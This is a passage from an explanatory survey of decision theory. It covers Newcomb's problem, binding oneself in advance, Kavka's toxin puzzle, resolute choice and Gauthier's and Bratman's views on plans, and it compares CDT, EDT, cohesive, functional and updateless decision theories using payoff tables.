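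When an EDT agent hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees. When she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and she can expect to win once, lose nine times and end up $7 down. A CDT agent, as Meacham describes her, ignores the announcements because they have no causal bearing on the games. She always bets on the Yankees and can expect to end up $7 ahead. (This may be too generous to CDT. If she is sure that she will bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, which gives her a reason to switch.)

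Binding helps the EDT agent here too. Before she hears any announcement, a plan to bet on the Yankees is worth its usual $0.70 per game, so she binds herself to it and also expects to make $7.

In both cases the EDT agent's trouble comes from something she learns before she chooses, and binding lets her choose first. The CDT agent's trouble in Newcomb's problem comes from the prediction, so binding can't help her if the predictor acted before she was born. The table gives average winnings when the predictor is right about the boxes 99 percent of the time.

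| Case | EDT, cannot bind | EDT, can bind | CDT, cannot bind | CDT, can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predicted after the agent could bind | $990,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Opaque box, predicted before birth | $990,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Transparent boxes, predicted before birth | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Yankees and Red Sox | −$7 | $7 | $7 | $7 |

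On these figures, an EDT agent who can bind herself does at least as well as a CDT agent in every case, while a CDT agent still loses out when the prediction is made early. So the Binding Principle strengthens the "why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT, even though causal decision theorists proposed it.

A critic of EDT might set a similar trap by supposing the agent is born knowing what is in the boxes. She could never bind herself before learning their contents, so she would two-box and usually end up poor. Meacham replies that this case is different because the argument has force only against someone who expects ahead of time that she will end up richer if she makes one choice, and then makes the other. This agent never expects one-boxing to make her rich. But a CDT agent could give a similar defense. She agrees that one-boxers are usually richer, but if the prediction preceded her birth,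 she never believes that one-boxing would have the *effect* of making her richer. Meacham's contrast between the two agents depends on taking "richer if she makes one choice" in the evidential sense, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether that sense is the right guide to action.

### Whether extra options change the problem

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle, although it would excuse CDT and EDT from much criticism. He compares it with an older defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. Death's appointment book, written weeks ago from a reliable forecast, lists the city where he will collect a certain man. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. The more confident he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the more reason CDT gives him to go to Damascus, and vice versa. Some philosophers respond that this instability tends to disappear if the man can decide by tossing a coin.

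Meacham objects that giving the man a coin changes the problem. He had two options, and the coin adds infinitely many more, one for each way of weighting it. The remedy also assumes that Death can predict what the man will do but not how the coin will land. If so, a fair coin raises the man's chance of survival from almost zero to one half. That is a reason to want a coin, but it doesn't settle what a man without one should do.

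Meacham says the same of binding. In Reed Richter's version of the story, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until he begins to expect that Death is waiting there, then turns round, and he keeps doing this until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. He spends four hours pacing in the desert, which he could have foreseen. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there. A defender of the Binding Principle concludes that the pacing does not count against CDT. Meacham thinks this shows only that the man would be fine in some other situation.

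The principle may look plausible because it resembles "ought implies can". Meacham agrees that if no rule could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold the result against CDT in particular. But he points out that some rules do avoid these disasters without binding. One is his own "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, and so lets Eve stop in time. He adds that the disasters are only one consideration, and that standard decision theory might still be the best overall.

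A planner faces a different problem from Newcomb's only if they act before the prediction. Lewis treated it as essential to Newcomb's problem that nothing the agent does now affects whether she gets the million. A planner who acts before the prediction can affect whether she gets it, but once the prediction has been made, the planner faces the same problem the agent will face later. So the advice to commit to one-boxing is uncontroversial only when the planner acts before the prediction.

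Extra information can change the problem too. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a predictor named Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, later takes both boxes, and finds the opaque one empty. The story seems meant to mock two-boxers, but Neal points out that the contestant knows how philosophy students usually choose. She can therefore work out that the box is empty without opening it, which effectively puts her in the transparent version of the problem, where EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

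### Does a rational agent need the capacity to bind herself?

Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. He notes that Meacham thinks it clearly false that they need a capacity to randomize, but Schwarz has defended that claim in earlier work, so the comparison gives him no reason to reject the claim about binding. If he is right, the binding acts were already part of the problem, at least for an ideal agent. An Eve who lacked them would be less than ideally rational, so what happens to her would be no objection to a theory of ideal rationality.

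Schwarz attributes this conclusion to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they write in their draft that being unable to bind oneself is *not* a deficiency in rationality. On their account, Eve is fully rational but unlucky in her circumstances. On both accounts the decision theory is not at fault, but Schwarz's leaves open what an agent who can't bind herself should do. Meacham complains that a theory for agents with perfect coins gives ordinary people little guidance, and one could say the same here.

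Schwarz's defence of two-boxing doesn't depend on this idea, though. On his view, a bound agent decides nothing at the boxes, so her one-boxing is no counterexample to the claim that two-boxing is the only rational *decision* there. A two-boxer can accept all the advice to bind oneself early and still tell anyone who arrives unbound to take both boxes.

### Acts, plans and characters

Another, pluralist response is that we can assess acts, plans and characters separately, and that the verdicts can conflict without any of them being mistaken. We assess each by asking what would happen if it changed while everything it doesn't influence stayed the same. When the agent is at the boxes, she gains $1,000 by taking both. Planning to one-box before the prediction gains her far more. If the predictor reads her character, she does better with a one-boxer's character, even if she never makes a plan.

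In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) calls CDT and EDT "present-directed" because both pick the option that is best at the time of decision, and he proposes evaluating plans from the beginning instead. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to test acts or decision theories, and he favours testing theories. If an experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If the experimenter varies the theory agents follow and lets the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million in both versions. EDT corresponds to a third experiment, which records the average return from each act without controlling for the prediction, and this favours one-boxing only while the box is opaque.

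The reply that the predictor merely rewards irrationality is strong as a claim about acts, since leaving $1,000 behind gains the agent nothing once she is at the boxes, but it is weaker as a claim about characters. Calling the one-boxer's character irrational assumes that a character is only as good as the acts it leads to, and here the agent gets the money because she has that character. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still point out that the agent at the boxes is choosing an act, when it is too late to choose her character. The pluralist can tell her that one-boxing would be a bad act from a good character, but this doesn't settle which boxes she should take. Greene's approach does settle it, but its defenders have to explain why she should follow the most successful theory when departing from it would gain her $1,000.

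Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim one theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. He proposes measuring a theory by what would happen if someone imposed it on a whole population, for example through education. In Newcomb's problem, this planner's measure favours two-boxing if the predictor has already filled everyone's boxes when the policy is introduced, and one-boxing if the predictor can still respond to the policy.

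### Whether the agent chose earlier

Some philosophers avoid the conflict between levels by placing the agent's real choice before the prediction. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn thinks this is true even of an agent who first considers the question after the boxes are full, because her deliberation only reveals a view she already held. Viger and colleagues treat the final choice as the result of a process that began before the prediction. If they are right, the one-boxer chose early enough to affect the contents of the box, so her choice should count as rational under CDT, and the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality fails.

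Neal objects that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach quite a different conclusion. He thinks Newcomb's problem must allow ample time for deliberation after the boxes are filled, because earlier deliberation might influence the prediction, and then CDT and EDT might not conflict. Early predictions are also awkward for the view Neal opposes. If the predictor works from DNA at birth, the agent would have had to choose before she was born. At most, a tendency to choose one way existed then, and whether a tendency is worth having is a question about character.

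Neal does allow one kind of case in which the choice might come early enough. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. CDT then recommends one-boxing, because her choice may determine what goes into the box.

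## Can a plan hold if nothing enforces it?

The planners who did well in Newcomb's problem had something to control their later selves, such as a contract, a gunman or an edit to their code. Most people who plan have only an earlier decision. An agent might decide at breakfast to one-box and, if the decision lasts until evening, collect the million without paying for any device. But she can already see at breakfast that she will gain $1,000 by dropping the decision once the predictor has acted.

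### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money is in her account by 10 a.m. She keeps it whether or not she drinks the toxin.

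Suppose she would pay $5,000 to avoid the illness. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $995,000 to her, and doing neither is worth nothing. But by the afternoon she has already won or lost the money, and drinking costs her $5,000 either way. She knows this at midnight. If she plans to collect the million and then change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that.

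The contract rules out the obvious remedies. She may not hire a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, sign away her assets to a political party she dislikes, or have a hypnotist implant the intention. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from their promises, and she isn't. She remembers Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that earlier winners all drank the toxin, but nobody has received the offer before.

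Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. He takes an intention to be a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act. In his puzzle, someone offered a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin has good reason to form the intention but no reason to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers agree an ordinary rational agent couldn't form this intention just by deciding to. The best-known dissenters are David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

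The billionaire pays for a sincere intention even if the agent later drops it, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the act. A decision to one-box therefore helps only as far as the agent is likely to keep it. If she sincerely decides to one-box and then, to her own surprise, changes her mind, a good predictor would have left the opaque box empty.

### Resolute choice and Gauthier's test

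A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point and rejects any plan she expects to abandon. If she follows CDT, she knows at breakfast that she will two-box, so she doesn't count one-boxing among the plans open to her. In 1990, McClennen defended *resolute* choice as an alternative. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she faced the decision fresh. She drinks the toxin, and she one-boxes if she decided to do so before the prediction.

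A resolute chooser still has her other options, so she is not bound in the strict sense. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that this account leaves too little room for her agency when she acts, making her more like a machine locked into the plan. If so, resolute choice is hard to distinguish from binding, and a two-boxer can say of it what Schwarz says of binding, that the agent makes no decision when she faces the boxes.

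In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a more selective view. In his version of Hume's story of the two farmers, the one who needs help first can get it only by sincerely assuring his neighbour of help in return. He will retire to Florida after the harvest, so if he always picks the act with the best consequences from then on, he knows he would break his word and can't sincerely give it. Gauthier infers that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the assurances it makes possible. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

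This leads to a test for whether to carry out a commitment. When the time comes, the agent compares how she expects her life to go if she keeps the commitment with how she would have expected it to go if she had never made one. If keeping it is at least as good as never having committed, she keeps it, even if breaking it would be better. The toxin drinker ends up with $995,000 instead of nothing, so she drinks. A buyer who offers $100 for something she could have had for $50 should still pay, as long as it is worth $100 to her.

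Most threats fail the test. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer with a ruined lane. She would rather maintain it alone, as she would have done had she made no threat. She therefore has no reason to carry out the threat, and since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make it.

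The test can be applied to an agent who decided to one-box before a 99 percent accurate predictor studied her. At the boxes, she expects $990,000 if she keeps to her decision and $991,000 if she doesn't. Without the decision she would have expected only $11,000, so she one-boxes. But if the predictor worked from her DNA at birth, her decision didn't affect what was in the box. Keeping to it would leave her $1,000 worse off than if she had never made it, so she takes both boxes. Read this way, Gauthier's test, like a CDT planner, favors one-boxing only if the decision came before the predictor studied her.

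The test also depends on what the agent has learned by the time she acts. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 units of value if his neighbour doesn't help him. Exchanging help is worth 8 to him with 80 percent probability and 0 otherwise, an average of 6.4, so a deal looks worthwhile. But before he has to return the help, he learns whether the exchange is worth 8 or 0. If it is worth 0, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so the test no longer requires him to keep it. The neighbour can foresee this. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if not, so he expects 8 from helping. He gets 9 if he doesn't help, so there is no deal.

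Transparent boxes create the same difficulty. If an agent planned to leave the $1,000 whatever she saw, and then saw an empty box, keeping the plan would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. She would take the money, so she can't sincerely make that plan. She can still plan to one-box if she sees the million, which is enough when the predictor forecasts only what she would do with a full box.

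Gauthier partly repairs this by letting an agent assess a whole policy. A firm that retaliates against every price cut may lose money on one retaliation and still do better than it would have with no policy. However, no policy can justify carrying out a threat if doing so would lose the agent more than the policy could ever gain. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a man who makes himself ignore all threats so that an islander with a bomb can't enslave him. The islander has a lapse and threatens anyway to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for the man to refuse and die, but later revised his view.

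Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that a rational intention to drink the toxin makes drinking it rational. Gauthier admits that it is coherent to say an agent should intend to drink but shouldn't drink. He objects that a rational agent would then have to outwit her own rationality, which she wouldn't have to do under another account of rationality. A causal decision theorist can accept that the agent would do better by deliberating in Gauthier's way and still say that drinking is a mistake. This is the earlier dispute about whether a good character makes the acts it produces good.

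### When is it reasonable to reconsider?

Michael Bratman gives plans less authority than Gauthier or McClennen does. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he argues that people need plans because deliberation takes time and because they have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Plans would be useless for these purposes if people constantly reconsidered them. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the theatre tickets cost more than she expected. She might change her mind if she thought it over, but the gain might not be worth the trouble of reconsidering.

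People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider an intention. They rely on habits, and Bratman calls it reasonable to follow such a habit if it serves the person's desires well enough in the long run. If it was reasonable to form an intention and reasonable not to reconsider it, it is reasonable to act on it, even if fresh deliberation would have led to another choice.

This gives one-boxing only a little support. If the transparent box held $1, reconsidering might not be worth the effort, but $1,000 is worth a minute's thought. Bratman also restricts the argument to people who don't stop to deliberate about reconsidering, to avoid "rule-worship", or following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. He reads McClennen as making no such restriction, and conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit the design of an AI planner better than it suits people.

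In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman turned to agents who do reconsider their plans. According to Alberts in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman found resolute choice too rigid, but also thought that people should sometimes stick to a plan against their current preferences. Under his no-regret condition, an agent should stick to the plan if, at its end, she would be glad to have done so and would regret it if she had given up.

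Someone who resolved to stop after one drink can meet this condition, because the next morning she will be glad if she stopped and sorry if she didn't. The toxin drinker can't meet it, because if she skips the toxin, she is rich and healthy the next day and has nothing to regret. The one-boxer is in a similar position. If she takes both boxes after all, she may wish the predictor had expected something else, but leaving the second box behind that evening would have made her $1,000 poorer. The condition gives her no reason to keep her decision to one-box, and if she foresees this at breakfast, she can't count on keeping it.

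### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The disputes turn on Dynamic Consistency, which Schwarz (2021) states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* as the principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out. From the planning standpoint, the agent compares whole plans as if she were sure to follow the one she chose. From the implementation standpoint, she asks at each step whether doing what the plan prescribes is rational. One might expect the two standpoints to agree if her basic desires stay the same, she updates her beliefs on evidence in the standard way, and she knows that she will choose rationally.

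Under CDT, one-boxing is the best plan for Newcomb's problem at breakfast, but the agent can't rationally carry it out in the evening. Economists know of similar cases. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they have set wages on that expectation, it can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster. If people foresee this, the result is high inflation without the extra jobs. According to the theory of rational expectations, people do foresee such things. In *An economic Newcomb problem*, Broome (1989) calls this theory a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem.

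A causal decision theorist can explain the disagreement by the fact that the predictor acts between breakfast and evening. Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses, rules out that explanation because the prediction precedes both of the agent's choices. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing her boxes, but before seeing inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

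| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Once she has chosen her boxes, she is almost certain that the predictor was right, so she bets "right". Both plans that include this bet are dominated. Two-boxing and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than one-boxing and betting "right", and one-boxing and betting "wrong" always pays $50 more than two-boxing and betting "right". Ahmed argues that this undermines the case for two-boxing, because if it is a mistake to choose an act when another would certainly have paid more, the same should be true of a sequence of acts.

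Schwarz replies that the agent controls only her present choice and should treat her later acts like those of another person. Two players who both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. The planning standpoint misdescribes the agent's situation because she doesn't control both of her choices at once.

The mismatch doesn't always cost her money. Suppose she can also choose her boxes by tossing a coin the predictor can't foresee. CDT then allows only one plan, which is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", and this pays $75 on average. If she takes the choices one at a time, Schwarz's preferred version of CDT has her one-box and bet "right", and she expects about $125. So a CDT agent who could commit to a whole plan would expect to earn less here than one who couldn't.

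Schwarz's reply is consistent, but it gives an unenforced plan little influence over what the agent later does. If her later self is like another person, her decision at breakfast has no more authority in the evening than a friend's advice.

### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn was a two-boxer for about thirty years before he concluded that a causal decision theorist should one-box. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) starts from the diagrams that represent a decision problem. In the usual diagram of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the act and from the prediction to the payoff. No arrow connects the act with the prediction, so two-boxing is best.

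The diagram leaves out the agent's decision, by which Spohn means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that leads to the act. He calls a model that includes it reflexive. The act and the prediction are correlated although neither causes the other, so they should have a common cause. The philosopher Ellery Eells had supposed that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. On his account, since she knows what her decision is, her act gives her no further evidence about that factor, and she should two-box. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause. Deciding to one-box then leads her to take one box and makes the million more likely.

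The expected payoffs are therefore the same as for a plan fixed before the prediction. Removing the decision from the diagram leaves an arrow from the act back to the prediction. According to Spohn, this arrow means only that the act and the prediction have a common cause, although it looks like backwards causation.

Spohn uses two stories about smoking to illustrate how his view differs from EDT. In the first, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Like other causal decision theorists, Spohn says a person who wants to smoke should do so. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person would then avoid having the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle are like the second story. In the toxin puzzle, the scanner responds to the decision and not to the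 drinking.

The argument assumes that the agent can commit herself. Spohn says that being decided means refusing to reconsider, or even to think that one might. If the agent expects to decide again at the boxes, he says, she hasn't yet decided. His model therefore contains only one decision, which she cannot later revise. A two-boxer will add a second decision at the boxes, after the prediction, where CDT recommends taking both. If the agent foresees this when she tries to commit herself, then by Spohn's own definition she has not decided to one-box.

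Spohn defends his definition with ordinary examples, such as going to bed with a plan and simply carrying it out the next morning, or arranging a holiday months ahead. People usually have no strong reason to drop such plans when the time comes, but the agent in the toxin puzzle does. Kavka also stipulated that she is not someone who always keeps promises to herself, whereas Spohn's toxin drinker seems to be someone who does.

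For Newcomb's problem, Spohn's account also requires the decision to precede the prediction, so he holds that deliberation at the boxes may only reveal an earlier commitment. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

Even an imperfect ability to commit would be valuable, since an agent who kept only some of her decisions to one-box would still get part of the planner's gain without paying for a contract. But if she reconsiders when she faces the boxes and follows CDT, she won't keep any of those decisions.

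## Can an agent without a planner act as a planner would have told it to?

Spohn's one-boxer has to decide before the prediction and never reconsider. Other proposals change the rule she follows if she does reconsider. Under such a rule, an agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem when standing in front of the boxes should do what a planner would have bound her to do, even though nobody planned anything.

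### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham calls his version cohesive decision theory. The agent compares the same comprehensive strategies that he uses to define binding. She scores each strategy S by the beliefs and desires she started out with, not the ones she has now:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w, and ic(w : S) is her initial credence (degree of belief) in w given that she acts in accordance with S. As with Meacham's formula for standard decision theory, one can read "given" evidentially or causally. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for the problem she faces.

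With an opaque box and a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the evidential version values one-boxing at $990,000, as EDT does, and recommends it. The two rules differ when both boxes are transparent, because the evidential version uses the agent's initial credences, which still include possibilities she has since ruled out by looking. If the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing the million, there are four strategies to compare.

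| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

The second strategy is best, so an agent who finds the million leaves the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent would take it.

The causal version gives the same advice only if her strategy can influence the prediction. If the predictor acted before she was born, the causal version should recommend two-boxing, as a CDT planner would.

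Meacham points out that his rule doesn't require willpower, foresight or an earlier commitment, so a cohesive agent, unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, need never have thought about the problem before. He also sketches a version in which each grand strategy covers every possible agent, and each agent does her part in the best one. This version coordinates different people as well as one person's choices at different times.

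However, the rule evaluates each strategy as if the agent were sure to follow it. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Under EDT, she should stay at home. The best comprehensive strategy is to go and not drink, so under the cohesive rule she should go, even though she will probably drink. A sensible planner who knew this would have kept her away. Cohesive decision theory therefore recommends what a planner would choose for a delegate who always complies. Compliance was also one of the assumptions behind the planner's gain in Newcomb's problem.

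### Outputs, policies and dispositions

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose the theory of that name (FDT), one of the logical decision theories that Yudkowsky favours. Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of a mathematical function, the procedure that turns the agent's beliefs and goals into an act. The agent asks which output would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. On this view, a good predictor has something like a second calculator, a model that works through the agent's own reasoning.

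CDT and FDT both evaluate an option by setting one variable in a diagram of the situation and tracing what follows. A CDT agent sets her physical act, which leaves the contents of the box unchanged. An FDT agent sets the output of her decision function, which changes the prediction as well as the act, so she one-boxes. She also one-boxes when she can see the million, and the second and fourth rows of the table above give the values of her options in that case.

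FDT differs from EDT when a correlation doesn't come from someone modelling the agent. The smoking lesion problem is like Spohn's first smoking story, with a lesion in place of the gene. On the simplest form of EDT, an agent shouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision function recommends. To support the distinction, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who can bind herself in advance to take only the opaque box and to refuse to smoke. She would make the first commitment, because it raises her chance of getting a million, but not the second, because it wouldn't affect her health.

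They concede that the lesion problem is confused, since the agent has to be unsure of her own desires, and they prefer a case of blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts perfectly how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if the house is sound and she would pay, or if it has termites and she wouldn't. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. But a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house is sound and saves her nothing when it has termites. A planner would have told her to refuse, as both CDT and FDT agents do.

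Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 blog post, an agent picks the whole policy she would judge best if she had not yet observed anything, and then applies it to what she sees. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, but they set it aside for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved. Suppose two copies of a program wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and win a prize only if one presses the left button and the other the right. A program that selects a policy can settle on "left in red, right in blue", while one that selects only its output for the red room has to guess what it would do in the blue one.

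Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory evaluates dispositions. In Schwarz's brief description of such theories, an agent chooses an act by asking whether agents who do well in such situations are disposed to choose it. He says these theories develop the idea that people should bind themselves to one-boxing in case they ever meet the predictor. Someone who had bound herself would one-box blindly, but these theories let her reach the same act by deliberating.

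### Setting aside what one knows

An agent who leaves $1,000 behind when she can see the million beside it seems to be ignoring what she knows. Yudkowsky and Soares try to make her choice look less strange with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, neither CDT nor EDT gives her a reason to pay. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. An FDT agent pays, so she usually gets the ride.

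The payoffs match those of the transparent boxes if the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. They also mention that a hitchhiker who doesn't pay betrays someone who saved her life. If that is why people think she should pay, the case doesn't support one-boxing, since taking the second box betrays nobody.

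Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should choose what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He answers that this objection is hard to state without assuming its conclusion. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the critic has assumed standard decision theory. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already being reasonable by her current credences. She also doesn't disregard what she has learned, because a comprehensive strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. The best strategy in the table above has her take the $1,000 if she finds the opaque box's counterpart empty.

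This shows that the complaint is not a proof, but an agent can still lose by acting as a planner would have told it to. Yudkowsky and Soares describe another blackmailer, who can start a program that will publish damaging information unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost her $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that she will pay, but wrongly predicts this of 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, though she would pay if the error rate were above 1 in 1,000. She refuses even after the blackmail letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. A planner would have been right to take that gamble on her behalf, but by the time she reads the letter the gamble has failed, and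 paying would leave her $999,000 better off.

Barnett accepts this sort of consequence in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. His policy-based version of CDT disregards some of the agent's observations. He argues that a theory must do this to account properly for predictors and simulations, and that it becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances. As with Gauthier's farmer, a critic can agree and still call the act a mistake. Greene notes that Frank Arntzenius calls people who one-box with transparent boxes "insane".

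It is also unclear which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first ones the agent happened to have. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set, so two agents in the same situation might get different advice.

### When a function could not have had another output

An FDT agent has to work out what would be true if her decision function had a different output. But logic determines a function's output for a given input. If the function outputs one-boxing, there is no possible world where it outputs two-boxing on the same input, just as there is none where 2 + 2 is 5. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

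Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the agent can't avoid the difficulty by asking what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor studied the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which is the original difficulty again.

Their formal theory avoids the problem by giving the agent a diagram that already shows what depends on her function's output. She then one-boxes because an arrow leads from that output to the prediction. This arrow is easy to justify if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, but harder if the predictor relies on a questionnaire or on what similar people have done. Causal decision theorists can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. FDT has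 no comparable method for inferring logical structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

They reply that people already reason this way. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if a conjecture were false, even though it may turn out to be necessarily true. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions about how particular predictions would change. Besides, CDT agents face a similar problem in a deterministic world, where they compare several acts although only one is physically possible. This last reply is a good answer to anyone who says that FDT agents are deluded about what they control, but it doesn't help us decide where the arrows belong.

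### Being the predictor's simulation

A CDT agent might also one-box without changing her decision rule if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating her and she is unsure whether she is the simulation. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she is. If she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box, so one-boxing gains $1,000,000 over two-boxing. If she is the real agent, one-boxing loses $1,000. Cooper and colleagues put the expected gain from one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

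One-boxing is better even if her chance of being the simulation is far lower, as long as it is above 1 in 1,001. The argument assumes that a simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets. It also differs from FDT, under which the agent treats a single choice as settling both the prediction and the act. Here she influences only the prediction if she is the simulation, and only the act if she is real.

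Cooper and colleagues model a less accurate predictor, which is right 75 percent of the time, by having it toss a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign credences in such cases, known as Sleeping Beauty problems. "Halfers" keep the chance of tails at one half, which makes the agent's chance of being the simulation 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to each occasion on which the agent might be choosing, which makes it 1/3. The expected gain from one-boxing is $249,250 on the first view and about $332,667 on the second, so the agent should one-box on either view.

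Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works for all problems of this kind. They combine CDT with a generalized form of thirding, under which the agent may think of herself as located in any part of the world that depends on her policy, even if no literal simulation takes place. They prove that CDT then always permits the ex ante optimal policy, in the evidential sense of "optimal", under two conditions:

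- Whatever depends on the agent's policy must respond smoothly to small changes in the probabilities with which she chooses each act. (In mathematical terms, the dependence must be differentiable.) Nozick's original predictor breaks this condition, since it leaves the box empty if the agent lets chance decide, however heavily she weights the odds towards one-boxing.
- Once the policies are fixed, any randomness in one choice must be independent of the randomness in the others.

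They also show that neither condition can simply be dropped. If the dependence can jump, there is a problem in which CDT can't permit the best policy under any sensible assignment of credences. They call an assignment sensible, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

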